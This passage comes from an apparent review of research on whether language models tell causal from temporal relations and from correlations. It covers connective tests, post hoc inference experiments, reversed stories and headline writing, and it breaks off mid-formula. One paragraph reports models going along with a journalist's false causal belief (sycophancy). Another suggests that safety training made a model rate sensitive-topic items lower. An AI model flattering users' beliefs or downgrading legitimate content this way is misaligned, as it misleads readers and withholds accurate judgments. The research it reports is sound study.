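Results from newer models also weaken the general case for perplexity. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compares the methods on a different question, whether models are sensitive to which part of a sentence is in focus. Asking the larger Gemma 4 models to choose between options worked much better than comparing probabilities. The paper suggests that the two methods may test different but equally real abilities, much like producing and understanding language in people. On that view, ExpliCa's perplexity scores show which connectives a model expects, and its prompting scores show how well the model can judge connectives when asked.

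### The Italian version and a human baseline

Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues translated the test into Italian to make ExpliCITA in *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian* (2025). They also compared the connectives English speakers preferred with the relations the designers intended. Each column below covers 200 pairs, each in two orders, for a total of 400 items.

| Connective people preferred | Written as causal | Written as temporal only |
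|---|---|---|
| So | 181 | 15 |
| Then | 17 | 207 |
| Because | 183 | 33 |
| After | 19 | 145 |

People preferred a causal connective for 48 of the 400 items written as temporal only (12%), and a temporal connective for 36 of the 400 written as causal (9%). Even in a carefully controlled test, some sequences evidently look causal to people, so a model that chooses a causal connective for the same items has made no error. These rates aren't a direct target for models because researchers score models against people's preferences, not the designers' intentions.

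On the temporal items, people also chose "because" over "after" more often than they chose "so" over "then". They chose "because" for 19% (33 of 178) of the items where they preferred "because" or "after", but "so" for only 7% (15 of 222) of the items where they preferred "so" or "then". Readers may look for a reason more readily when a text mentions the later event first, or "because" may sound better than "after" in these sentences. GPT-4o's tendency to make mistakes on reversed pairs may have the same cause.

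Bondielli and colleagues tested 20 models on the Italian items, using multiple-choice prompts and, where possible, perplexity. None of the GPT models reached 70% accuracy, and the GPT-4o family scored about 20 percentage points lower than in English. Models trained from scratch on Italian did no better than multilingual models adapted to it. Perplexity again gave better results than prompting for every open model except the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the gap was again smaller for larger models.

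The drop from English to Italian probably overstates the effect of language. The English scores leave out unrelated pairs, but the Italian test appears to include the 400 unrelated items and to count one connective as correct for each, even if people disliked all four. Bondielli and colleagues also took the correct answers from English speakers' ratings, and Italian readers might have preferred other connectives. In DiscoGeM 2.0, German and French readers often differed over translations of the same text.

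One of the 20 models, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason before answering. Its accuracy improved greatly when it could write out its reasoning, and it came close to the GPT models. This surprised Bondielli and colleagues, who had expected reasoning to matter less when the choice is between explicit connectives. The model reasoned almost entirely in English, so it may also have benefited from working in a language it knew better. It could write up to 10,000 tokens, while the other models were limited to 20 and some of them failed to give a usable answer.

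### Skill with causes, or a habit of answering "cause"?

Bondielli and colleagues found that the 20 models handled causal relations slightly better than temporal ones. They suspect that wording partly explains the difference, especially in smaller models. Italian writers commonly put *perché* ("because") or *quindi* ("so") between two clauses, but they express time order in many ways, including adverbs and verb tenses. The test's causal sentences may therefore be more familiar to the models. The two largest GPT models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had the least bias.

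A model can also score high on causal items by answering "cause" too often. Suppose one model correctly labels 80% of causes but also labels 40% of sequences as causal, while for another model the rates are 90% and 50%. The second model scores higher on causes because it answers "cause" more often. The difference between the two rates is 40 points for both models, so the second is no better at telling causes from sequences.

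In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu and Baraniuk (2025) asked 21 models whether one statement explained another. Smaller models tended to reject causal links too often and larger ones to accept them too easily. Even the best model scored only 0.55 on a measure of agreement that counts both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The Qwen ratings above show some signs of the same shift. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose for "so" and "because" but fell from 0.72 to 0.53 for "then". Accuracy also rose for "after", so a growing bias toward causal answers can't fully explain the changes. GPT-4o's best ratings are more encouraging because they were about equally accurate for "so" and "then", which would not happen if the model simply favoured causal answers.

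### Adding pictures

In *Seeing Cause and Time*, Ergoli, Bondielli and Lenci matched 388 of the causal and temporal pairs with images, mostly photographs from the web. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the first task, the models received only the two images and had to classify the relation as causal or temporal.

Llama identified 86% of the causal pairs and Gemini only 58%, but Llama got just 40% of the temporal pairs right and Gemini 87%. If every wrong answer was the other label, Llama called 60% of the temporal pairs causal and Gemini 13%. Subtracting these rates from the rates of correct causal answers leaves 26 points for Llama and 45 for Gemini. Llama's high score on causal pairs came largely from its tendency to label pairs of both kinds causal. The same calculation gives 79 points (91% minus 12%) for people reading the sentences, though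 their task was easier because text can make explicit what an image only suggests.

Both models had a strong bias towards iconic order, taking the left-hand image as the earlier event. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (2025) also reports that models score only slightly above chance on causal order in images, and attributes this to a lack of causal language in their training data. But two separate photographs often don't show which event happened first, and a person would probably read them from left to right as well. Ergoli and colleagues don't compare the models with people who saw only the images.

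In their next tests, when Gemini had to choose a connective from the images alone, its F1 was 0.28 for "because" and 0.09 for "after". Adding the sentences raised these scores to 0.65 and 0.51, compared with 0.66 for "so" and 0.70 for "then". Llama hardly improved, scoring 0.06 for "because" and 0.14 for "after" even with the sentences.

Gemini also rated complete items, with images, sentences and the connective people preferred. Of its 31 most unusually low ratings, 13 were for pairs about sensitive subjects such as religion, immigration or drugs, which Miliani and colleagues had deliberately included. Ergoli and colleagues suggest that safety training lowered these ratings. A sensitive subject can therefore lead a model to reject "because" even if it has correctly identified how the events are related.

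The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, and there seem to be no published results on this data for 2026 models, so GPT-4o's 0.78 is a poor guide to what the strongest current models would score.

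## Do models read a cause into the order of events or the order of mention?

Models have read a cause into both the order of events and the order of mention. In a 2024 experiment with invented events, an older model mostly reproduced the order in which its training sentences mentioned two events, whatever those sentences meant. When the researchers varied that order, the model began to treat the earlier event as the cause. Models from 2024 also misread stories that tell causes after their effects. Newer models handle time order better, but can still make mistakes when both the story and the question mention the later event first.

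Take two sentences that report the same sequence:

- The council raised parking fees before shop sales fell.
- Shop sales fell after the council raised parking fees.

Neither sentence says that the fees caused the fall in sales. A model that treats the event mentioned first as the cause will label the fees as the cause in the "before" sentence and the falling sales as the cause in the "after" sentence. A model that treats the earlier event as the cause will choose the fees both times, which is a post hoc inference.

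When a text tells events in iconic order, both habits give the same answer. Only reversed tellings can separate them.

### A hundred invented events

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, separated the order of events from the order of mention in tests of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. A model may know that smoking causes cancer because it has read that it does, so questions about real events can't show whether it infers causes or remembers them. The researchers therefore invented 100 events with names such as "event67". They generated a hidden graph of which event causes which and arranged the events in time so that no effect came before its cause.

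They then wrote 40,000 short scenarios containing statements such as "event67 occurred prior to event71" and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 36,000 of them. These statements never mention causes. Many are about events with no causal link in the hidden graph, so the order of two events doesn't reveal whether one caused the other.

For the test, Joshi and colleagues took pairs in which X directly causes Y in the hidden graph and compared three claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. They worded each claim in several ways, such as "event1 can cause event2", and measured the probability the model assigned to the last event number given the rest of the sentence. They counted the claim with the highest average probability as the model's answer.

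### The order of mention

One copy of the model learned only from sentences that name the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and another only from sentences that name the later event first ("Y followed X"). The table shows how often each copy chose X as the cause.

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
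| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two test wordings mean the same thing, so a model that had inferred which event was the cause should give the same answer to both. Instead, each copy preferred the sentence that named the events in the order it had learned. The copy trained on "X preceded Y" chose "X causes Y" over "Y causes X", but it also chose "X is caused by Y" over "Y is caused by X", which contradicts its first choice.

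A further check suggests that this result had little to do with causation. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal sentences with ones such as "X is related to Y", the "X preceded Y" copy scored 98.14% with matching order and 0.92% with reversed order. A model trained on many sentences in which "event12" follows "event10" will probably complete almost any sentence that starts with "event10" with "event12". This is closer to memorizing word order than to inferring causes, but someone who asked the model for causes would still get a wrong answer.

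The effect depended on repetition. When trained on an eighth of the scenarios, the "X preceded Y" copy chose X as the cause 52.77% of the time with matching order and 35.18% with reversed order, and the gap was wider for pairs it had seen more often. The larger versions, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also relied on mention order.

Ordinary text partly supports treating the first-mentioned event as the cause. Joshi and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for 40 well-known causal relations, such as bacteria causing infections, counting places where cause and effect appear within 50 characters of each other. The cause came first 60.77% of the time. Guessing that the cause comes first would therefore help a model predict the next word, but it would give the wrong causal direction about two times in five.

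Reliance on mention order is easy to reduce when researchers control the training data. The model relied on it much less when just 10% of the statements named the events in the other order.

### From "earlier" to "cause"

When mention order was mixed in both training and testing, the model could use the time information in the sentences. For 76.85% of pairs, it concluded that the later event didn't cause the earlier one, which is the only causal conclusion that time order supports. Guessing would give 50%.

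The model also tended to conclude that X caused Y when told that X happened before Y. Joshi and colleagues report that all three sizes of the model chose this answer more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options, and that the rate rose with size.

However, 33.3% is too low a baseline. A model that correctly rules out "Y causes X" because Y came later has two options left, and the text gives no reason to prefer either. If it guesses, it will choose "X causes Y" half the time without committing any fallacy. A simpler version of the test avoids this problem by offering only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y". The seven-billion-parameter model chose the causal claim for 71.29% of pairs, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

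A general bias toward positive claims can't easily explain that figure. Joshi and colleagues ran the same two-way test on a copy of the model trained on counterfactual statements, and it chose the causal claim only 54.62% of the time. The rise with model size also doesn't seem to come from larger models ruling out backward causes more reliably, since their accuracy at this hardly changed.

The model inferred causes from time order, which doesn't justify them, but the copy trained on those "what if" statements failed to infer causes that the statements do justify. One of them is, in effect, that event58 has only one cause and wouldn't have occurred without event84, which implies that event84 caused event58. With three options to choose from, this copy reached such conclusions for only 28.70% of pairs, no better than guessing.

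### A true conclusion from bad evidence

All the pairs in the post hoc test are causal in the hidden graph, so the model is right when it answers that X causes Y. Joshi and colleagues count this answer as correct in the experiment on mention order but as an error in the experiment on time order.

Inferring a cause from order alone is a mistake even when the conclusion is true. Someone who knows only that the council raised its fees before sales fell, and concludes that the fees were to blame, may be right. But she would have concluded the same if a recession had caused the fall, because her evidence doesn't distinguish the two cases. The experiment shows that the model makes this unjustified inference, but it doesn't measure how often the resulting conclusion is false. Measuring that would require pairs with an order but no causal link, which the post hoc test leaves out.

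The model may also have had a slightly better cue than time order. The researchers built each scenario from causal chains, so causally linked events probably appeared together more often than unrelated ones. If the model used that pattern, it was inferring cause from correlation, which is a different mistake from inferring cause from sequence.

### Teaching the model not to assume a cause

To correct the habit, Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements to the training scenarios that one event can cause another or that it does not, including in scenarios that also gave the events' order in time. The model could thus learn that an earlier event is only sometimes the cause of a later one.

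They then tested the model on pairs for which it had seen no causal statement. It now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", which shows that training can stop a model from inferring cause from order.

But the test pairs are still causal in the hidden graph, so the repaired model's usual answer, that there is no causal link, is false. It is also as unsupported as the old answer, because the order of two events doesn't show whether one caused the other. The right answer would be that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, but the test has no such option. Most possible pairs among the 100 events have no causal link, so the model may simply have learned from the added statements that causes are rare. Guessing "no link" on that basis is sensible when evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the lack of evidence.

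### Stories told backwards

Invented events with names like "event67" stop models from relying on prior knowledge, but they make the text unlike ordinary prose. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead used short stories to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

They first had a model generate events and linked them into a causal chain, such as an art exhibition that led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The model then wrote a story with one sentence for each link. The forward version states each cause before its effect. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, which was possible because of the wine tasting, which took place as a result of the exhibition.

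These stories state their causes outright, with phrases such as "because of" and "as a result of". A wrong answer here contradicts the text, whereas Llama 2's post hoc answers only claimed causes that the text didn't state. The stories are also clear enough for people to follow, since researchers who hadn't seen the chains recovered the right order from 98 of 100 randomly chosen stories.

The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser, directly or indirectly. They did very well on forward stories, but their accuracy fell on reverse stories, and it fell further as the chains in those stories got longer. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor giving worked examples made much difference, even though one of the examples was a story told in reverse.

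The same drop appeared in stories built from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. A model wrote the sentences for some of these stories, and the researchers made the others by joining real sentences from the web.

Poor writing in the reverse stories may explain part of the drop. One story, about a bankruptcy that leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger, repeats the sentence about the sting of rejection three times. Another, made of sentences from the web, jumps from a serial bully to an advertisement for secured loans. Still, the models could extract the right chain from reverse stories when asked for the whole chain, so the stories weren't unintelligible to them.

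### When the story contradicts what the model knows

General knowledge, like mention order, can lead a model to misread a text. Yamin and colleagues also wrote forward stories with unlikely causes. In one, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness and then to better cognitive function. A model that answers from general knowledge will deny that the job increased happiness, even though it does in the story.

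A CauseNet story counts as a conflict if it links two events and the model itself, when asked, answered that one doesn't typically affect the other and that such an effect would be atypical. One chain, for example, leads from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and source of sentences | No conflict, direct question | Conflict, direct question | Conflict, step-by-step reasoning | Conflict, using the extracted chain |
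|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | 99.8 | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | 90.9 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1, model-written | 88.4 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1, web sentences | 81.6 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 30 points when a story conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, even though these stories were told in forward order. Tests with familiar events told in forward order can therefore hide reliance on prior knowledge as well as on mention order.

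Some of the "errors" in the web stories are debatable. Each story combines sentences from different pages about different situations, so the first event may not cause the last even if every step is true. In one chain, higher prices reduce demand and reduced demand lowers prices. A reader could accept both steps and still doubt that higher prices cause lower prices. The prompt tells the model to go by the story, which makes a "no" harder to defend but not absurd.

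### Why extracting the chain first seems to help

For the last column of the table, the researchers instead asked the model to write out the whole causal chain, then checked which of the two events came earlier in it, without asking the model a further question. This worked about as well for reverse stories as for forward ones, and almost as well with conflicts as without.

The improvement is large, but the procedure also makes the task easier. For the CauseNet stories, the prompt listed the events and required a single chain containing all of them. In such a chain, every pair of events has a causal link in one direction or the other. The model only has to put the events in order and can't answer "no effect", which is the answer that prior knowledge encourages when a link is unlikely.

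Results for more complicated stories fit this explanation. In some, one event has two effects or two events share an effect, so not every pair of events is causally linked. Models did slightly worse on these stories than on simple chains, and extracting a graph first didn't noticeably help.

Another result suggests the format isn't the whole explanation. For the stories about invented chains, Yamin and colleagues also gave the model its own extracted ordering along with the story, and explained that each item was a cause of every item after it. Although the prompt now contained the information the model needed, its accuracy on reverse stories fell back to its level without the ordering.

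Yamin and colleagues suspect that building a graph makes a model work through the whole story, and that the model returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again. Whatever the reason, a model can extract the right causal order from a text and then fail to use it when answering a question about that text.

### Does next-word prediction explain the errors?

Some researchers trace these mistakes to the way language models work. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, contrast two ways of breaking down a probability. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

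P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes only:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

In their example, rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk, so a causal model leaves rain out of that prediction. A language model still has "rain" in its input when it predicts the words about walking. Likewise, if a text mentions two unrelated events, the one mentioned first can influence the model's predictions about the other. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related argument that models tend to misread unfamiliar text when it doesn't present events in causal order.

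This explains how the shortcuts could arise, but not why they would be unavoidable. The language model's formula holds for any sequence of words, including sequences that describe a causal system perfectly. A well-trained model could learn that having "rain" in the input makes no difference once the ground is wet. GPT-4o also predicts one word at a time, yet it extracted the right chains from stories told backwards. What a model has learned from its data probably matters more than the direction it reads in.

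Tests that swap cause and effect without a surrounding story are hard to interpret. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reversed pairs of climate-related causes and effects, and models classified about half of the reversed pairs as causal. A model that always treats the first event as the cause would do this, but so might a model with accurate knowledge of the climate, because the climate contains feedback loops. For instance, warming melts ice, and the loss of ice causes more warming. The paper warns that some pairs are reasonable in both directions without context.

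### Is it the story's order or the question's?

In Yamin and colleagues' test, the story and the question each mention events in a particular order. For example, "Did the exhibition cause the fundraiser?" names the exhibition first. They compare forward and reverse stories without separating the results by the order of events in the question, so the drop could depend on the order in the story, the order in the question, or both together.

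*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, separates the order of events from the order of mention, but it tests time order rather than cause. It uses 360 English stories and 13 possible relations between two events, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". The models were given each story with a list of its events and had to fill in a grid with the relation for every pair. The table gives their accuracy on pairs in which one event simply came before the other.

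| Model | Told in the order they happened | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.543 | 0.415 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.436 | 0.282 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.450 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.257 | 0.175 |

Overall scores are low largely because of formatting errors in the grids. A row with one symbol too many or too few counted as entirely wrong. On reversed pairs, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini followed the order of mention.

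When the researchers controlled for the distance between the events in the text and for the correct relation, reversal no longer had a significant effect on any of the four models. According to the study, this doesn't show that the models avoid the shortcut. Each question asks how an event relates to one further down the list, so the correct answer is "after" exactly when the list puts the later event first. Holding the correct answer constant therefore also holds the order of the list constant. Since the list and the story agreed on the order of 93.3% of all pairs, this left hardly any variation with which to detect an effect.

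In a second analysis, which left out the correct relation, three of the four models did significantly worse with both orders reversed than the separate effects of the two orders would predict. Their odds of a right answer were between about a tenth and a fifth of the predicted odds. The extra drop was not significant for GPT-6-Luna.

Counting only the pairs that each model answered, DeepSeek was right on 74% when both the story and the list put the later event first, and on 91% to 92% otherwise. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar pattern, with 71% when both were reversed. Gemini was right on less than 40% whenever the list put the later event first, even if the story told the events in order, so it seems to have relied on the list more than on the story.

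Given these results, the earlier fall in accuracy on backward stories doesn't prove that a model treats the order of telling as the order of events, because the wording of the question may also contribute. At least two of the newer models could handle a flashback when the question listed the events in the right order. But the study doesn't test whether models read causes into the order of events or the order of mention. A model could correctly place a fee rise before a fall in sales and still infer, without enough evidence, that the rise caused the fall.

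Flashbacks also have grammatical signals that a model could use. In one of the stories, the reader learns late that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", and "had been" shows that this happened before the surrounding events. But tense can also mislead a model. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a tendency to judge the order of events from how often their combination of verb tenses goes with each order in the training data. A model that learns those frequencies will misjudge the order in sentences that break the pattern.

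### "Was washing" or "washed"

People also use a verb's aspect, which can present an action as ongoing or completed, to find a cause. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. In one of their 16 stories, Rob is on kitchen duty while Alisha looks after the living room. Rob "was washing the dishes" in one version and "washed the dishes" in the other. Alisha then waters the plants and starts to arrange flowers in a special vase. After a few sentences about her terrible day, there is a sudden loud noise.

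Either the dishes or the vase could explain the noise, and both events come before it, so the order of events doesn't show which one caused it. "Washed" presents the job as done, while "was washing" presents it as unfinished, which keeps it available as a possible cause. Earlier studies found that people name the first event as the cause more often when the verb describes it as ongoing.

The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1, what caused the final event, using 30 variations of the prompt. On average, the models named the first event in 35% of their answers when it was ongoing and 17% when it was complete, so the verb form shifted their answers in the same direction as people's. But most models named the ongoing event less often than people did, and all of them named the completed one much less often. About a third of people named the dishes as the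 cause even after Rob had "washed" them. Larger models' answers were closer to people's, but only for ongoing events.

The story doesn't include the cause of the noise, so these differences aren't errors in the usual sense. A model that ignores the dishes once Rob has washed them is arguably reasoning more strictly than the people who blame the dishes. Distance in the text may also play a part. In a separate task, models completed a word fragment that fit a word from the first event. They used that word 52% of the time when the fragment came soon after the event, but 39% when it came after the surprise at the end.

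The models also probably weren't influenced for the same reason as people. If Lena "was running down the stairs", we can't assume that she reached the bottom. When asked whether "Lena not downstairs" was true of such a story, people gave the expected answer, "true", 71% of the time and models only 18%. For "Lena ran down the stairs", both accepted "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time. The models mostly treated the unfinished action as finished, yet they were still more likely to name it as a cause. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may notice "was washing" because that verb form is unusual for a main event in a story, without working out that Rob is still washing the dishes when the noise comes.

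## Can models tell a reported correlation from a reported cause?

Larger models can usually recognise a sentence that states a cause, but there is much less evidence that they recognise one that states only a correlation. When three models from 2024 wrote headlines about meaningless correlations, two presented about a third of them as causal. Reasoning models from 2025 did fairly well at a formal puzzle about which causal relationships a set of correlations allows, at least when the prompt described the procedure.

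These results come from different tasks. Suppose a report says "In towns where parking fees are higher, shop sales are lower." A model might have to:

- recognise that the sentence doesn't claim that fees reduce sales
- rewrite it without adding that claim, for example in a headline
- deduce from this and other correlations whether any causal conclusion follows

Recognising and rewriting are discourse tasks because the model has to keep to the claims in the text. Deducing is formal inference, which a model can do by applying rules to letters such as A and B, without any ordinary prose. A model can also learn that "linked to" signals a correlation without being able to work out when correlations support a causal conclusion. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about performance on the others.

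### Recognising a statement of association

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, tested recognition with 100 short statements, of which 37 were causal, 45 non-causal and 18 correlational. The causal statements include "The heavy rain caused widespread flooding in the city" and conditionals such as "If it rains, the ground will get wet". "Students who study more tend to get better grades" is one of the correlational statements.

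The prompt gives a statement and ends with "This statement expresses a causal relationship:". Katz then compared the model's surprisal at "True" and at "False" as the next word:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word)

The word with the lower surprisal, meaning the more probable one, counts as the model's answer. Katz also tried two other answer formats ("Yes" or "No", and another two-way choice) and varied how much the prompt explained about causal relationships. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four versions of Qwen2.5, averaged over the answer formats, with correlational statements counted as not causal.

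| Model | Full definition | Short definition | No definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 68.0 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 75.7 | 72.7 | 69.3 |
| 14 billion, base model | 76.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 78.0 | 77.0 | 76.7 |

Of every 100 statements, 37 are causal, so a program that always answered "False" would be right 63% of the time. Without a definition, the smallest model made about 55 errors per 100 statements. At most 37 of those errors could be causal statements it missed, so it must have called at least 18 non-causal statements causal.

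The larger models' scores don't show that they recognise correlations. A model could call all 18 correlational statements causal, classify the other 82 correctly and score 82%, which is higher than any score in the table. Katz doesn't give a separate score for the correlational statements. For the one about students, most of the models leaned towards "True", though in some conditions they were close to undecided.

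Asking for a rating gave better results. When the prompt asked how causal a statement was on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, the larger instruction-tuned model's ratings fell on the correct side of the midpoint for 89% of the statements on average. If correlational statements again counted as not causal, the model must have rated at least 7 of the 18 correctly. For the statement about students, the models tended to give ratings near the middle.

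Eighteen statements are too few for a precise estimate, and one researcher wrote and labelled all of them. Some of the labels are also debatable. Katz gives "As temperatures rose, the ice cream sales increased" as an example of an association, but hot weather makes people buy ice cream. So a model that answers "True" may be wrong only about what the sentence claims.

Some tests with "correlation" in their name don't measure this distinction. In one task from *ClimateCause* (2026), a model receives pairs of causes and effects from climate reports and decides whether they change in the same or opposite directions. Every pair is causal, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a correlation from a cause.

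### Writing headlines about correlations

A model that recognises a correlation may still exaggerate it when it writes. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, gave models 100 research abstracts, each reporting a correlation between two things with no plausible causal link. They picked the correlations at random from a website that collects such coincidences, and asked the models to act as journalists and write a headline about the findings.

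Three of the researchers sorted the headlines into four types, which they took from a 2020 study of press releases by Yu, Wang and colleagues:

| Type | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational | "linked to", "associated with" | "Math Degrees and Dollar Store Searches: A Surprising Link Revealed!" |
| Conditional causal | "may" or "might" with a causal verb | Taylor Swift's popularity "may be driving up" fossil fuel use |
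| Direct causal | "leads to", "drives", "reduces" | "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" |
| No claim | Neither | A headline that only calls the case "curious" |

The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini presented the correlation as a cause in 35% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often. Carro and colleagues describe its rate as close to the 22% that Yu and colleagues found in press releases written by people. This comparison is rough because the press releases covered real research, in which a causal link was often plausible.

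In a second test, the prompt came from a journalist who wrongly believed that the abstract reported a cause. All three models wrote causal headlines more often, with the largest rise, 17%, for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still exaggerated less often than the other two had without the misleading prompt. Since the abstracts hadn't changed, the extra causal headlines came from the journalist's stated belief. This is sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user believes.

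The experiment doesn't show that the models misread the abstracts. A headline has to be short and catchy, and "Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" looks like a pun on balloons and wind. The models might have answered correctly if asked whether the abstract established a cause. Someone who reads only the headline still sees a causal claim, although they probably wouldn't believe this one.

The absurd topics also make it hard to predict how often models exaggerate real findings. They may lead models to write joke headlines, which would raise the rate, but they also make it obvious that the causal claim is false. A correlation between coffee and heart disease could plausibly be causal, so models may exaggerate it more often. Longer summaries might be more accurate than headlines, since they have room to mention other explanations. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current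 models.

### Two true statements

Two statements can both be true and share a topic without one explaining the other. Liu and Baraniuk's CLEAR-3K tests whether models can recognize this distinction, using 3,008 questions from Indian teaching materials for grades 9 to 12. Each question pairs an assertion with a proposed reason, and the model must decide whether the reason "causally explains" the assertion.

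In about 1,900 of the questions, both statements are true. For example, one question pairs the statement that the cerebellum coordinates movement with the statement that the medulla controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both facts are about the brain, but neither explains the other. In the remaining questions one statement is false, so the answer is always "no".

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure of agreement mentioned earlier, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

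MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of real explanations the model accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of non-explanations the model rejects, and FP is the number it accepts.

For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 accepted 938 real explanations and rejected 237. It also accepted 169 non-explanations and rejected 546. Its MCC is therefore

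(938 × 546 − 169 × 237) / √(1,175 × 715 × 1,107 × 783) ≈ 0.55

None of the 21 open models Liu and Baraniuk tested did better when both statements were true. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each of the five families. The two GPT-5 models answered a smaller sample of 400 questions, half of which had two true statements.

| Model | Real explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected | MCC |
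|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 79% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 85% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, 4 billion | 78% | 65% | 0.43 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 78% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |
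| GPT-5-nano | 74% | 80% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 66% | 0.55 |

Liu and Baraniuk report that models go from too sceptical to too accepting as they grow, and this shift is clear in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But the smallest Llama accepted 12% of real explanations and 13% of non-explanations, so it rejected most of both without telling them apart. The other three families don't show the same shift. Gemma 3 was too accepting at every size, and the larger Phi-4 rejected more non-explanations than the smaller one while accepting at least as many real explanations.

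On this small sample, GPT-5-mini accepted more explanations of both kinds than GPT-5-nano, but the two models identified explanations about equally well, with nearly the same MCCs.

Unclear answers probably don't explain why the scores go no higher than 0.55. Two experienced teachers checked 300 of the questions and agreed with the original answers 96% of the time, far more often than annotators agree about implicit relations. The models were good at rejecting pairs that contained a false statement. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rejected 94% of these, compared with 76% of the pairs in which both statements were true but one didn't explain the other.

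To find out why models accept bad explanations, Liu and Baraniuk used another model to measure the similarity in meaning between the two statements in each pair. The non-explanations that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. They conclude that models use similarity as a substitute for causal understanding.

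The difference is small, less than half the usual spread between pairs. It is also only a correlation, since the researchers didn't vary similarity alone. Similar pairs may be harder to judge. Pairs that were real explanations also had higher similarity than pairs that weren't (0.586 versus 0.555 on average), so even a perfect model would accept pairs with higher similarity on average. *CausalFlip* (2026) describes a more direct test, with questions designed so that a model relying on similar wording will tend to choose the wrong causal answer.

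CLEAR-3K also covers more than causes. A quarter of its questions are about mathematics. In one, an angle measures 110° because it forms a straight line with a 70° angle. The reason explains the assertion, but it isn't a cause in the way that rain is a cause of wet ground. The test is closest to the PDTB's broad Cause label, which also covers justifications, and it doesn't test whether models can interpret reported correlations.

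### How a common cause produces a correlation

Even a model that reads every sentence correctly may draw the wrong conclusion from numbers. Suppose a recession leads councils to raise parking fees and leads shoppers to spend less, while the fees themselves have no effect on sales. Figures for 200 towns might look like this:

| | High-fee towns | Sales fell | Low-fee towns | Sales fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
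| In recession | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Not in recession | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Psychologists call the difference between the two rates a contingency:

P(sales fell | high fees) − P(sales fell | low fees) = 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24

Falling sales are much more common where fees are high. But among towns in recession, sales fell in 60% of both groups, and among the others in 20% of both. If the government set fees at random, sales would fall in 40% of towns at either level. Writing "do" for setting something from outside, the causal effect of the fees is

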